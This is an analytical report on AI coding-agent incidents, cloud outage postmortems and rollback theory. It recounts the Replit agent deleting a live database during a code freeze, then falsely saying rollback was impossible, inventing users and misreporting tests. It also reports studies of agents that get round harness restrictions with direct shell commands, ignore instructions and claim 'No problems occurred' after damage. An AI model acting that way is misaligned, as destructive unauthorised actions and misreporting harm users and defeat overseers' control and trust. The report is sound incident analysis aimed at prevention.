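Replit's platform lets people build software by describing what they want to an AI agent, a practice known as vibe coding. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was using it to build an app. In mid-July 2025, on or just before his ninth day of work, the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies.

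Lemkin had declared a code freeze, during which nobody may change the system. SaaStr counts eleven warnings to the agent in capital letters. The agent then received empty results from some database queries and ran a destructive command without asking. LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) quotes the agent's later admission that it had acted "without permission during an active code and action freeze".

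The freeze existed only as text in a conversation, and according to SaaStr, Replit's platform had no way to enforce one. The development and live versions of the app also shared a database, which Lemkin's team had not realised. An agent working on the development version could therefore destroy customer data. Separate databases would have prevented the loss even if the agent had ignored every instruction. Replit began introducing them within days, and its chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised a mode in which the agent could plan but not change anything.

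The agent told Lemkin that Replit's rollback did not cover databases and that the agent had destroyed every version of his database. He tried the rollback anyway, and on 18 July he posted, "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work." Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually, but he clearly says in his own post that he used the rollback.

The agent's answer contradicted Replit's documentation. According to a passage quoted by The Stack, a rollback included "any database changes". Neon, whose database technology Replit used for the feature, had also described checkpoints that saved both code and data.

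Many reports call the agent's answer a lie. Masad attributed it to the agent's lack of access to the relevant internal documents, which suggests a confident guess. Missing documents would not explain LatestLY's report that the agent also invented 4,000 users and misreported test results. Either way, if Lemkin had accepted the answer, he might have given up on data that he could restore in one step. He told Fortune that he would now challenge such a claim.

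The agent's incorrect explanation nearly made the harm permanent. An audit log of the command's effects could have shortened the recovery by showing which data the agent had deleted and that the checkpoints had survived. Without one, Lemkin had to find this out by experiment.

The correct answer to his question has since changed. Under Replit's current rules, a rollback restores the database only if the user selects it, and even then only the development database, while the live database needs a separate procedure. An agent relying on the 2025 documentation would now overstate what a rollback can restore, so a team needs to rehearse recovery on its own system before giving an agent write access.

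### Patterns across hundreds of reports

Three cases could easily be unrepresentative, and several researchers have collected many more. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. About 70% came from GitHub, where developers report software faults, and the rest came from social media, forums, blogs and a vulnerability database. They classed 158 as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as exploits that showed a way to attack, and 83 as weaknesses with no demonstrated impact.

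The harm analysis covered the 207 incidents and exploits, except for reports that lacked the relevant detail. Where the agent's reaction was clear, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases, acknowledged the harm and apologised in 21%, and lied in 11%. One agent wrote "No problems occurred" just after erasing a file. The lies included fabricated test results and invented recovery steps. As the Replit case shows, it is easier to establish from a public report that such a statement was false than that the agent intended to deceive.

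These figures are a serious problem for any plan that relies on the agent to explain what went wrong, because an agent that has not detected the damage will leave it out of its account. People usually did better. Where their awareness was known, 83% noticed the harm immediately, 10% found out later, and 8% never did, typically because the agent had silently leaked a password or key.

Noticing the damage quickly often did not help. Of the cases where the researchers could judge recoverability, 40% were unrecoverable (23% total loss and 17% partial loss), 29% took substantial effort to reverse, and 31% were easy to reverse. The unrecoverable share is probably higher than it would be among all agent mistakes, since people have more reason to complain publicly about files they cannot get back. It also includes leaked secrets, which no backup can retrieve. Most of these agents were working on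 developers' own computers, which may have worse backups than a well-run live service.

The study also shows why restrictions fail. Zhong and colleagues found that 218 of the 290 reports involved a fault in the harness, the program that carries out the model's commands, and 168 involved a fault in the model. Many reports involved both.

- In 77 reports, the agent could get round a restriction by typing commands directly. If the harness blocked its built-in tool for deleting files, for example, it used the operating system's delete command.
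- In 52, a filter judged commands by their wording and missed their effects. A filter that blocks one delete command may let through several others that do the same thing.
- In 56, the model did not follow explicit instructions. Sometimes it ignored them, and sometimes they had dropped out of its working text during a long session.

The agent at PocketOS similarly bypassed Railway's protected dashboard by sending a command directly. A hard limit on one tool is therefore weak if the agent can get the same result another way. Zhong and colleagues propose putting the controls in the filesystem itself, and they built YoloFS, a filesystem that holds an agent's changes for review.

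### Harm and demonstrations of harm

Many alarming reports about agents describe something a researcher made an agent do in a test. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) separates realised harm, in which a real party suffered a consequence, from demonstrated capability. The Replit incident counts as realised harm. A successful theft of company emails would too, but the registry codes a June 2025 demonstration against Microsoft 365 Copilot as demonstrated capability because nobody documented harm to a customer.

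The registry has 487 records of events disclosed from 2022 to September 2026. Its compilers searched 17 kinds of source, found 602 candidates and merged the duplicates. How an event came to light almost determines whether it involved actual harm.

| How the event came to light | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Safety failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
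| Vulnerability reported to the vendor | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Of the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself acted, 81 (24%) involved realised harm. That percentage applies only to the records the compilers found, and it rose to 40% when they removed the ten websites that supplied the most records.

Realised harm appears in 8% of the registry's records on agents that needed approval and in 54% of those on fully autonomous agents. This gap is not strong evidence for approval gates, because the group that needed approval contains only two records of real-use attacks or safety failures, compared with 33 for the fully autonomous group. The rest are vulnerabilities and demonstrations, which seldom involve realised harm at any autonomy level. Kumar and colleagues therefore draw no conclusion about autonomy from these figures.

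The registry is more useful for checking whether safety tests cover the right events. Each of the 1,054 test cases in InjecAgent, a widely used test set, includes an attacker who plants instructions for the agent. The PocketOS, Amazon and Replit incidents involved no attacker, and neither did any of the registry's 92 safety failures. An agent could therefore pass every InjecAgent test and still delete a live database while trying to be helpful.

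### What people could still do

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the people affected, sorting 695 incidents from two public repositories into 12 types of breakdown in the interaction between people and agents. One type is a boundary violation, in which the agent reaches or acts beyond what users understood they had delegated. In another, users have no timely chance to intervene.

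All 12 kinds of failure occurred at both low and high autonomy, but in different forms. In 2023, a journalist could close the window when Microsoft's chatbot declared its love for him. Lemkin learned of the deletion after it was complete. The people who lost access to Cost Explorer had never dealt with Kiro. Wang and colleagues conclude that what a person can know, stop and undo depends critically on how an organisation deploys an agent, especially on how much the agent does between human checks. The same model's failures can therefore be recoverable in one company and unrecoverable in another.

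The incident collection by Wang and colleagues partly supports the precondition claim, because it treats visibility and reversibility as properties that an organisation can build in. It offers less support for relying on approval alone, since it includes failures that an approval checkpoint would have missed and others in which supervision lapsed while the system still seemed to be working. However, the collection defines agents broadly enough to include chatbots, so many of its incidents have little bearing on live operations.

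### Missing cases and distorted ones

None of these collections can give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many times agents acted without causing an incident. Kumar and colleagues compare their registry to NASA's voluntary reporting system for aviation, which also cannot be used to estimate how often events happen. Malik's figures from Microsoft's network have a denominator, but they cover selected incidents at one operator, and incident reports from elsewhere, however numerous, neither confirm nor contradict them.

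Public reports also make safeguards look less effective than they are, because people have little reason to publish anything when an engineer rejects a dangerous command or a rollback repairs the damage in a minute. When incidents do become public, the sources often omit what protections were in place and whether they worked. Kumar and colleagues therefore left the performance of controls out of their quantitative analysis.

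Whether an incident becomes public depends heavily on who suffers the loss. Crane and Lemkin run their own companies and were free to post about what happened. Both drew large audiences, and Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views within days. The Amazon case reached the public through unnamed employees. In March, Fortune (2026) described a later series of outages at Amazon. An internal document had originally cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor, but according to CNBC, someone deleted the reference before the meeting where staff were to discuss it. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI was not the cause.

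The repositories miss many public cases too. Wang and colleagues checked a sample of 280 records that their search had passed over and found 23 relevant incidents, which suggests that the search missed more than 200 in all. The 23 fit their existing categories, so the other missed incidents may not add new types of failure either.

Retelling can also make a disputed account look firmer. The Financial Times reported that engineers had allowed Kiro to make changes. OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), another AI-generated entry, calls those changes "unauthorized". Wang and colleagues' introduction says that Kiro bypassed the required sign-off by two people, without mentioning that Amazon blames the engineer's permissions. All three versions appear to come from the same few anonymous employees, though a reader could mistake them for independent confirmation.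 Amazon's internal postmortem could show which version is closest to the truth, but the company has not published it.

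## Outage postmortems: how one change disrupts other systems

Public accounts of agent incidents usually describe only the resource the agent deleted, while cloud companies' postmortems of their own large outages often trace a fault from one system to the next and give a time for each step. The companies attribute the four outages below to ordinary automation, configuration changes and software bugs rather than AI agents. But an operational agent would make the same kinds of change, such as updating a record, altering a permission or moving traffic.

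### AWS, October 2025

DynamoDB is a database service that customers and many other AWS services rely on. Programs find it through DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that a program called the Planner regularly writes a plan of which machines should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, independently apply these plans. On the night of 19 October, two Enactors interfered with each other.

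1. One Enactor was running unusually slowly. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in force, but that was no longer true when it reached DynamoDB's main record for the Northern Virginia region.
2. Another Enactor finished applying a much newer plan and began a routine clean-up of old ones.
3. The slow Enactor overwrote the new plan with its old one. The clean-up then deleted the old plan, which removed every address from the record.
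4. The automation could not repair the empty record, so engineers had to step in.

Programs lost access to DynamoDB at 11:48 PM. Engineers found the cause within 50 minutes and restored the DNS records by 2:25 AM. DynamoDB recovered within another 15 minutes, but EC2, the service that rents out virtual machines, did not.

EC2's management software holds a lease on each physical server and needs DynamoDB to renew it. Many leases expired during the outage. When DynamoDB came back, the software tried to renew them all, but there were so many that attempts timed out and went back into the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse" and had no established procedure for it. At 4:14 AM, engineers limited incoming work and restarted some of the machines running the software, which emptied their queues.

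New virtual machines could start again by 5:28 AM, but a backlog of network updates left many without working connections. Automatic health checks alternately failed and passed these machines, which triggered an automatic failover that took capacity out of service. Engineers turned off the failover at 9:36 AM. The event ended at 2:20 PM, and AWS restored the last clusters of Redshift, its data analysis service, at 4:05 AM the next day.

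### Google Cloud, June 2025

*Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (Ventrata, 2025) reproduces Google's incident report on an outage that affected Ventrata's web checkout and payments. In May, Google had added code to Service Control, which checks whether each request is authorised and within its quota. Google released the code region by region, but the faulty part ran only when a certain kind of policy arrived, so it never ran during the release.

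On 12 June, a policy with blank fields entered a Google Cloud database. TechRadar's *We know what caused the recent massive Google Cloud outage* attributes this to an invalid automated quota update. The database copied the policy worldwide within seconds, and Service Control crashed repeatedly in every region.

Engineers identified the cause within 10 minutes and had turned off the faulty code everywhere within 40. Smaller regions then began to recover. In Iowa, one of the largest regions, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the database they all read from. Google had not programmed the copies to wait for random, increasingly long intervals before retrying. Engineers slowed the restarts and sent some traffic to other databases, and full recovery there took up to 2 hours 40 minutes. Some products took longer, and the incident entry stayed open for 7 hours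 27 minutes, according to Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025).

### Cloudflare, November 2025

Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites and filters out attacks. Cloudflare (2025) traces its outage to a change in database permissions at 11:05 UTC on 18 November. The change let users see more tables, as engineers intended. But an existing query was written for only one visible set of tables, and it began to return duplicates. Its output went into a file that Cloudflare uses to recognise bots, and the duplicates pushed the file past the 200-entry limit of the software that reads it. That software crashed on machines across the network.

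Cloudflare regenerated the file every five minutes, and at first only some parts of the database had the new permissions. Good and bad files alternated, so the network kept recovering and failing. The company's separately hosted status page also went down by coincidence. Engineers suspected an attack and took more than two hours to focus on restoring an old version of the file.

Engineers deployed the old file at 14:30, and most traffic flowed again. Then a backlog of login attempts, multiplied by retries, overloaded the dashboard that customers use to manage their settings. The engineers added capacity, and everything was working by 17:06.

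This outage is a good argument for keeping an audit record, because a list of recent changes would have included the permission change made about 20 minutes before the first errors. Somebody would still have had to pick out that change, probably from among many others, and connect it to a crash several steps away.

### Microsoft, November 2026

Microsoft 365's email service failed for almost a day on 12 and 13 November 2026. Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) describes a bug in a Windows fix that Microsoft had installed in July on its gateway servers, which email connections pass through. Microsoft had tested the fix on smaller machines, and it ran without trouble for more than three months. Under heavy load, however, it made newer servers with many processor cores seize up.

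About 15 hours before the outage, automation moved traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, onto the same gateway. Nearly 14% of server capacity was already out of use. When traffic peaked during American business hours, servers began to lock up, and the automatic failover sent their traffic to healthy servers, which then locked up too. In under two hours, more than 80% of the servers had stopped responding.

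Microsoft's usual tools for undoing changes did not help, because the faulty change was months old. Waiting traffic also overloaded each server as soon as it restarted. Engineers began installing a fix at 07:20 UTC on 13 November and brought servers back in batches. *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026* (Redmond, 2026) gives the official duration as 23 hours 50 minutes.

The final report corrected early coverage that said no email had been lost, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026). Some delayed messages to consumer mailboxes inactive for more than 30 days expired, and the senders received failure notices. Restoring the servers did not reverse these external effects.

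| Outage | What set it off | Time until engineers reversed or disabled it | Time until main recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | An old DNS plan overwrote a new one | 2 h 37 min | 14 h 32 min |
| Google Cloud | A policy with blank fields | 40 min | Up to 2 h 40 min in Iowa |
| Cloudflare | A change in database permissions | About 3 h | About 5 h 40 min |
| Microsoft | High load on servers with a hidden bug | 15 h until the fix began | 23 h 50 min |

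At AWS, about four-fifths of the outage came after engineers had corrected the original error.

### How the damage spreads

Shared dependencies let one fault spread to systems that appear separate. Google Cloud divides its London region into zones so that one can fail without the others. When a zone lost power on 20 October 2026, regional services kept sending requests to components in that zone and waiting for responses. Workloads moving out of the failed zone also used up the spare capacity in neighbouring zones (Google Cloud, 2026).

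Two automations acting at once can do harm even if each follows its own rules. Deleting an old plan, as the AWS clean-up did, is correct only if the plan is not in use.

Retries multiply load when a system has the least capacity to handle it. In a nationwide halt to US flights in November 2026, about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds saturated an aviation network. *Incidents in the news* (Hochstein, 2026) reports that the authorities suspect a newly installed router was the cause.

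**Changes sent everywhere at once** leave no healthy region to compare with or fall back on. Google and Cloudflare had reasons to move fast, since quotas apply globally and bots change tactics quickly. But a fast change can do damage before even a fast rollback takes effect. In February 2026, a faulty clean-up task at Cloudflare withdrew about 1,100 blocks of customers' internet addresses before engineers could revert it, according to Cloudflare (2026). Some customers restored their own service through the dashboard, but others had lost configurations and needed a deeper repair, according to ilert's *Postmortem Library*. Hochstein (2026), in *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage*, points out that Cloudflare had been automating a dangerous manual operation to make it safer.

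**Recovery tools that depend on the failed system** are unavailable when people need them. Google's status page went down with its cloud, which delayed the first public notice by about an hour. Many Cloudflare customers could not log in to the dashboard because the login page used a Cloudflare service that had also failed. A recovery system can also cause damage. In November 2026, services at a backup site belonging to Workday, a payroll and personnel software company, unexpectedly wrote to the live databases and left their data inconsistent.

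Reversing a change often works. In February 2026, a configuration change to a safety filter disrupted all Gemini models on Google Cloud. Engineers rolled back the change and added capacity, and service returned in just under two hours. Famous postmortems and public reports of agent incidents probably make rollback look less effective than it usually is.

### Overloads that sustain themselves

AWS's lease queue fits the description of a metastable failure, an overload that keeps itself going after its trigger has gone. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (2021) brought many such failures, which look different on the surface, into one framework. In a passage quoted by Brooker (2021), the paper treats the feedback loop as the root cause because many different triggers can start the same loop. Metastable failures account for four of AWS's 15 major outages in a decade, according to Metadata's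 *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*.

Charapko (2024) describes a hypothetical service that can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 750. Once overloaded, it recovers only if the load falls below 500. Suppose the shop's checkout has this capacity and load, and a customer's browser resends a request once if it gets no answer within five seconds.

The agent restarts 20 of the 40 checkout servers at the same time to clear their memory. For one minute, the remaining servers can handle only 500 requests a second, and a queue of at least 15,000 builds up. The return of all 40 servers removes the trigger, but a new request now waits at least 15 seconds, so the browser times out and retries. The servers still process the abandoned request when they reach it. They therefore handle each customer request twice, and 1,500 requests arrive each second at servers that can handle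 1,000.

| Situation | New requests per second | Including retries | Capacity | Queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal running | 750 | 750 | 1,000 | None |
| All servers back, queue still long | 750 | 1,500 | 1,000 | Grows by 500 a second |
| Shop admits fewer customers | 400 | 800 | 1,000 | Shrinks by 200 a second |
| Shop turns off retries | 750 | 750 | 1,000 | Shrinks by 250 a second |

The queue shrinks only when λ(1 + *r*) < *C*, where λ is the number of new requests per second, *r* is the number of retries for each request and *C* is the capacity. With one retry, λ must be below 500, which matches Charapko's threshold. At 750 new requests per second, checkout is safe while responses are prompt but cannot recover once they are late.

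Rolling back the release would not help at this point, because the servers already have their full capacity. An agent that saw latency still high might conclude that its first restart had failed and restart the servers again, which would remove half the capacity a second time. Some of the abandoned requests would also complete orders, so the retries would send more duplicates to billing.

Delay also lengthens the recovery. If the shop waits ten minutes before admitting fewer customers, the queue reaches about 315,000 and takes another 26 minutes to clear. These figures are only illustrative, because real queues usually have a maximum length and customers leave.

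### What an agent needs to know before it acts

**The agent should have a current dependency map.** The map should show which systems rely on the one the agent is about to change, and how they behave when it fails and when it returns. For checkout, it must include billing, the email service and the retry rule. It must also match the system's present state. Before the London power failure, engineers had disconnected one of two power feeds for repairs. Sensors still detected voltage on that feed, so the controller did not start the generators and blocked the staff's attempt to switch supplies remotely.

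An agent needs to check for other changes in progress when it starts and again at the moment it makes its own change, or else reserve the system so that nobody else can alter it in the meantime. The slow Enactor showed that a check at the start is not enough. The agent also needs to know about recent changes that are still having an effect, such as Microsoft's transfer of Teams traffic.

The relevant measure of spare capacity is how much would remain at peak load while the agent's action is under way and every failed request is being retried. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining mathematical models and simulations to predict when a service is vulnerable. A check based on such a model could have blocked the simultaneous restart of 20 servers and allowed one or two at a time.

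The agent, the model behind it, its credentials, its connection to the system and the rollback tool should all keep working if a change goes wrong. Google's Gemini outage in February also affected the company's AI support agent, which relied on Gemini models. An agent in that position could make a change and then be unable to undo it.

Ordinary software can check much of this and block an action without relying on the agent's explanation. Explanations, audit records and rollback don't automatically include these checks, so an agent could have all three safeguards and still start the checkout overload.

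Even complete answers would miss some failures. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) states that without the hidden bug, the reduced capacity, the Teams traffic and the American peak would together have been within normal limits. The traffic move would therefore have passed a capacity check based on normal figures. Making changes in small steps and limiting their speed is a better protection against unknown bugs. AWS is adding a limit on how much load-balancing capacity an automatic failover can remove.

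### From fixed automation to agents

These lessons apply directly to the effects of an agent's changes, because a queue grows at the same rate whether a script, an engineer or an agent restarted the servers.

The postmortems also weaken the rival claim that tested reliability and tight permissions are enough. The Enactors had permission to update DNS records because that was their function. Google's code had gone through a gradual release, and Microsoft's fix had run for months. Like the collections of agent incidents, however, postmortems can't be used to calculate a failure rate. The companies also write the postmortems themselves, and details can change between versions. Microsoft's final report attributes the missing capacity to planned maintenance, whereas Office Watch's summary of the preliminary report attributes it to an unrelated fault.

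These lessons apply less well to how an agent chooses its actions. AWS could turn off the Planner and Enactors worldwide and fix the timing flaw. An agent may act differently next time, so correcting one bad sequence of actions gives less assurance about the next. Conflicts also become more likely as the number of agents grows. Three Enactors form three pairs that might interfere, while 20 agents working on the same systems would form 190.

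On the other hand, an agent might handle situations that a fixed script cannot. After the London power failure, engineers saw that storage devices were still recovering and held back services that would have made matters worse. A capable agent might have made the same decision. But Hochstein (2026), in *Omnipresent availability risks in cloud software*, counts the unusual changes people make to resolve an incident as an unavoidable risk. AWS's engineers spent almost two hours trying different measures on the lease queue before they found one that worked. An agent would also have had to experiment on a live system, and the postmortem can't show whether it would have been as careful.

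## Theory: what rollback can and cannot restore

Anyone who tries several repairs on a live system needs a way to undo the ones that fail. Computer scientists studied this problem for decades before AI agents existed, mainly in databases and in groups of programs that exchange messages. Their work explains how a shop can restore its checkout servers in seconds and still spend days issuing refunds.

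### All or nothing, inside one database

A transaction is a group of changes that a database makes completely or not at all. Suppose checkout records an order and then reduces the stock count by one. If the machine crashes between the two changes, the database removes the order, using a log that holds the earlier value of everything it changed. When both changes succeed, the transaction commits, which makes them permanent. Until then, the database usually locks the affected records so that nobody acts on an order that might still be removed.

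This protection ends when the transaction commits. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* discusses transactions committed in error, which pass the database's checks but which people later recognize as mistakes. Standard recovery cannot undo them. Agents often make this kind of mistake. Railway's software, for example, correctly carried out a valid request to delete PocketOS's data.

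The protection also covers only changes inside the database. Putting an order, a card charge and an email into one transaction would require checkout, billing and the email service to lock their records until all three were ready to commit. Reactive Design Patterns' *Saga* warns that a shared lock is resource-intensive, and that a network failure can make it impossible to obtain. An outside payment company is also unlikely to let a shop lock its records.

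Long transactions cause trouble even within a single database. They can deadlock, which means that transactions wait for each other and none can proceed. An analysis cited in *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) found that the frequency of deadlocks grows with the fourth power of the number of records a transaction uses, so doubling that number makes deadlocks 16 times as frequent. An agent that held locks during a ten-minute investigation would also keep customers waiting for those ten minutes.

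### Sagas

Garcia-Molina and Salem's solution was to give up "all or nothing" for long jobs and offer a weaker guarantee. A saga is a series of ordinary transactions, *T*₁ to *T*ₙ, each of which commits on its own. Every transaction except the last has a compensating transaction, *C*ᵢ, that offsets it. The last needs none, because the job is complete once it commits. The system guarantees that one of two sequences will run:

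*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ

*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ⱼ, *C*ⱼ, …, *C*₂, *C*₁

Here *j* is the number of steps that had committed when the job stopped. Suppose a customer wants seats on five flights, as in one of the paper's examples, and the fourth flight is full.

1. *T*₁ reserves a seat on the first flight and commits. Other customers can book on that flight immediately.
2. As *T*₁ ends, the system logs which program would cancel the reservation and the details that program would need.
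3. *T*₂ and *T*₃ do the same for the next two flights.
4. *T*₄ fails, and the database removes its unfinished changes in the usual way.
5. The system reads the log backwards and runs *C*₃, *C*₂ and *C*₁. If it crashes partway through, the log shows which cancellations remain.

Compensation reverses a step's own change but does not restore the earlier state. If the first flight had 40 reservations, *T*₁ makes it 41, and another customer may then make it 42. *C*₁ subtracts one, leaving the correct 41, because restoring the old count of 40 would erase the other customer's booking. But if someone saw a full flight in the meantime and booked with another airline, cancelling the reservation does not bring that customer back. Garcia-Molina and Salem accept that one saga can read another's partial results, and that reversing a step doesn't force the reversal of everything that relied on it.

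A system can also recover forwards, by finishing the job. This needs no compensating transactions, but it works only if every step eventually succeeds when retried. If an agent loses its connection after updating 25 of 40 servers, it may do better to update the other 15 than to undo the first 25, provided the update itself is sound.

Compensations can fail too. If one contains a bug, rerunning it will probably produce the same error and leave the saga stuck. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest writing an alternative version in advance or having a programmer repair the faulty one. They call manual repair inelegant but practical, since a stuck saga holds no locks and other work can continue. Letting other work continue may be a drawback on a live service, because customers can keep placing orders against half-corrected records.

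Some actions can be compensated for only weakly, or not at all. A second letter can explain that the first was a mistake, and a bank can stop a cheque, but according to the paper, it may be impossible to undo a missile launch.

### Messages to the outside world

Research on crash recovery deals with the same limit. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) covers programs that regularly save their state as a checkpoint and restart from it after a crash. The survey calls everything that cannot be relied on to roll back the "outside world". For example, a printer cannot take back a printed character, and a cash machine cannot recover the money it has given a customer.

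This creates the output-commit problem. Before a system sends output to the outside world, it must ensure it can recover the state from which it sent that output, whatever fails later. Otherwise a bank's computer could pay out cash, crash, restart from an earlier checkpoint and have no record of the withdrawal. Saving the state first prevents this but delays each output.

That solution keeps the record consistent with the output, but it does not prevent or correct wrong output. The survey assumes that a faulty program stops, and excludes programs that keep running incorrectly. An agent can therefore satisfy the output-commit rule by saving its state before it sends an email, even if the email goes to the wrong customers.

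Guarding against an agent's mistakes requires a stricter version, in which the system holds each output until it has been checked. *Atomix* (2026), a design for agents' use of tools, does this with emails, money transfers and physical actions. Its software replies to the agent that the request is queued, then carries it out only when the whole workflow commits. If the workflow fails first, no email is sent. The method can't help when the agent needs the result of the held action to choose its next step, and it helps only with errors found before the commit.

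### The domino effect

Messages between programs can spread a rollback. Suppose a shop's checkout and billing programs save checkpoints at different times, and the shop restores checkout to its 12:00 checkpoint.

1. Checkout sent billing an order at 12:05. Billing now has an order that, according to checkout's records, nobody sent.
2. To remove it, billing returns to its latest checkpoint before 12:05, which it saved at 11:50.
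3. Billing had sent checkout a payment report at 11:55. Checkout's 12:00 state includes that report, but billing no longer has any record of sending it.
4. Checkout therefore returns to its previous checkpoint, from 11:30. That cancels an order it sent at 11:40, which billing's 11:50 state includes, so billing must go back again.

Elnozahy and colleagues describe how this domino effect can return every program to its starting point, losing all work done since then despite the saved checkpoints. The programs can avoid it by coordinating their checkpoints so that the saved states match, or by logging messages and replaying them in the original order.

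Both remedies need cooperation from every system involved. PocketOS could not count on that when it restored its old backup, because a payment company such as Stripe will not roll its records back three months because one client has. The only remaining option is to compare the two sets of records and correct the differences.

### Rewind, repair, replay

Restoring a backup also discards everything that users have done since. Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, set out to avoid that loss for the people who run an email service. They cite studies that blame operators' errors for roughly 20% to 50% of system outages. Their undo tool works in three steps:

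1. **Rewind.** The whole system, including its operating system, returns to a snapshot from before the damage.
2. **Repair.** The operator makes any changes needed to stop the problem from happening again.
3. **Replay.** The software repeats what users had asked for since the snapshot, this time on the repaired system.

The tool sits between the users and the mail server and records each request before the server handles it. It stores what the user wanted, such as deleting a particular message, and ignores what the server did in response, since the server may have been faulty. If a misconfigured spam filter has discarded wanted mail all morning, the operator can rewind the server to the previous night, correct the filter and replay the deliveries so that the lost messages reach users' inboxes.

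Rollback is harder when users have already seen the state that the operator undoes. For example, a corrected filter might remove a message that somebody has read. The tool therefore records what each user saw, usually as a hash (a short digital fingerprint), and compares it with what the same request returns during replay. Differences that nobody saw need no action, since most are benefits of the repair. When a user did see the earlier version, the tool puts a message in their mailbox to apologise and explain the change. If someone deleted an email after reading it and the repair has altered its text, the tool can cancel the deletion and let the person decide again whether to delete it.

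Mail that the server wrongly rejects needs different treatment because the sender is outside the system. The tool immediately tells the sender that delivery has failed but that the server will keep trying, typically for four hours. An operator who fixes the fault within that time can still deliver the message and prevent the final failure notice. Once that notice has gone out, the tool no longer delivers the message during replay, because the sender may already have reacted to the failure.

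In a test with 10,000 simulated users, rewinding took 590 seconds. The storage system's restore function took only 8 seconds, but it destroyed all later snapshots, so an operator who chose the wrong restore point could not undo the choice. Replay ran about 1.3 times as fast as requests had arrived at peak load, so half an hour of peak traffic would take around 23 minutes to replay. During rewind and replay, new mail waits and users can read their mailboxes but not change them.

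Brown, Chung and colleagues (2004) later tested an undo tool for email services with human participants. They found benefits for dependability, but also behaviour that needed improvement.

Email suits this method unusually well because users expect some delay and nearly all requests use a few standard commands. Replay would be riskier for a shop, since repeating a morning's orders would charge every card again unless the billing system filtered out orders it had already handled. Brown and Patterson also do not attempt what they call "unsending e-mail on the Internet".

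### Three operations with one name

"Rollback" can refer to at least three operations on an agent's work. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, distinguishes them.

Internal-state rollback restores what the agent has stored. In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) consider this always possible for the agent's working text, since software can cut the text back to an earlier step. Long-term memory is harder to restore because, as Ding and colleagues point out, a deleted memory can survive in a summary the agent wrote from it. Restoring the agent changes nothing outside it. If the agent restarts checkout at 2:05 and its memory is then rolled back to 2:00, it may restart checkout again. The recovery procedure by Zhai and colleagues therefore plans the next steps from both the shortened text and the current state of the outside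 world.

Workflow rollback compensates for a task that stopped partway, as a saga does. External-effect rollback repairs a change already committed outside the system, such as a payment or a deletion. Ding and colleagues coded 435 works and found that only 27 offer any of these operations. They expect external-effect rollback to be the rarest.

The precondition claim is therefore incomplete until it specifies which rollback operation an agent must have. A product that can restore only the agent's conversation would meet a loosely worded rollback requirement without protecting the shop's customers.

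### Sorting actions before they happen

Zhai and colleagues assign every action to one of four classes.

| Class | Meaning | Cost of undoing it |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | Only reads, so there is nothing to undo | None |
| Reversible | An exact inverse exists | Usually small |
| Compensable | No exact inverse, but a follow-up action can make the result acceptable | Always some |
| Irreversible | No compensation exists, or it costs too much | The unwanted effect stays |

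Engineers normally use "idempotent" more broadly, for any action that has the same effect whether it runs once or several times. Setting a price to $40 is idempotent in that sense, even though it changes the system.

Zhai and colleagues prove that no planning method can avoid the costs in the last two rows once the agent has acted. The proof follows directly from the definitions, so it adds no new evidence about agents. A more capable model may choose better actions, but it still can't unsend an email. An organisation can therefore lower those costs only by changing the tools or the order of work, for example by adding a cancel command or leaving irreversible steps until last.

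They also define a reversibility ratio, the share of an agent's tools that are idempotent or reversible. The ratio alone is a poor guide to risk, because an agent with 19 tools for reading measurements and one for deleting databases has a ratio of 0.95.

The same action can also move between classes. For example, deleting a volume on Railway was reversible when someone did it in the dashboard but not when a program did. Brown and Patterson noted in *Rewind, Repair, Replay*, an earlier paper on their undo method, that the line between recoverable and non-recoverable changes is hard to draw. In classical planning theory, according to *POLAR* (2026), an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the initial state. In operations, the agent or an engineer must also know the sequence, have permission to run it and finish before the damage spreads.

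### Good changes made since the bad one

A rollback can work as intended and still do harm. Suppose the shop releases its faulty checkout version at 9:00 and ships 11 more changes by noon, including a security patch at 10:30. If the agent restores the 8:59 version, latency falls but the security hole reopens. Papapanagiotou and colleagues call this the Intervening Pull Request Problem. As with the flight with 42 reservations, restoring an old value erases other people's work.

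The problem grows as development speeds up. Google's engineers write that organisations are aiming for up to four times their earlier output with AI coding tools. At that rate, the shop would have shipped around 44 later changes by noon instead of 11. Reversing only the faulty change is possible in principle, but some of the later changes may depend on it.

Google's engineers recommend two alternatives. One is a feature flag, a setting that turns part of a program on or off without replacing the release. If the shop had put its new cache behind a flag, the agent could switch off the cache and keep the security patch. Google's staff turned off the faulty code in a similar way during the June 2025 cloud outage. However, the team has to build the flag in advance, and switching off a feature does not correct data it has already written.

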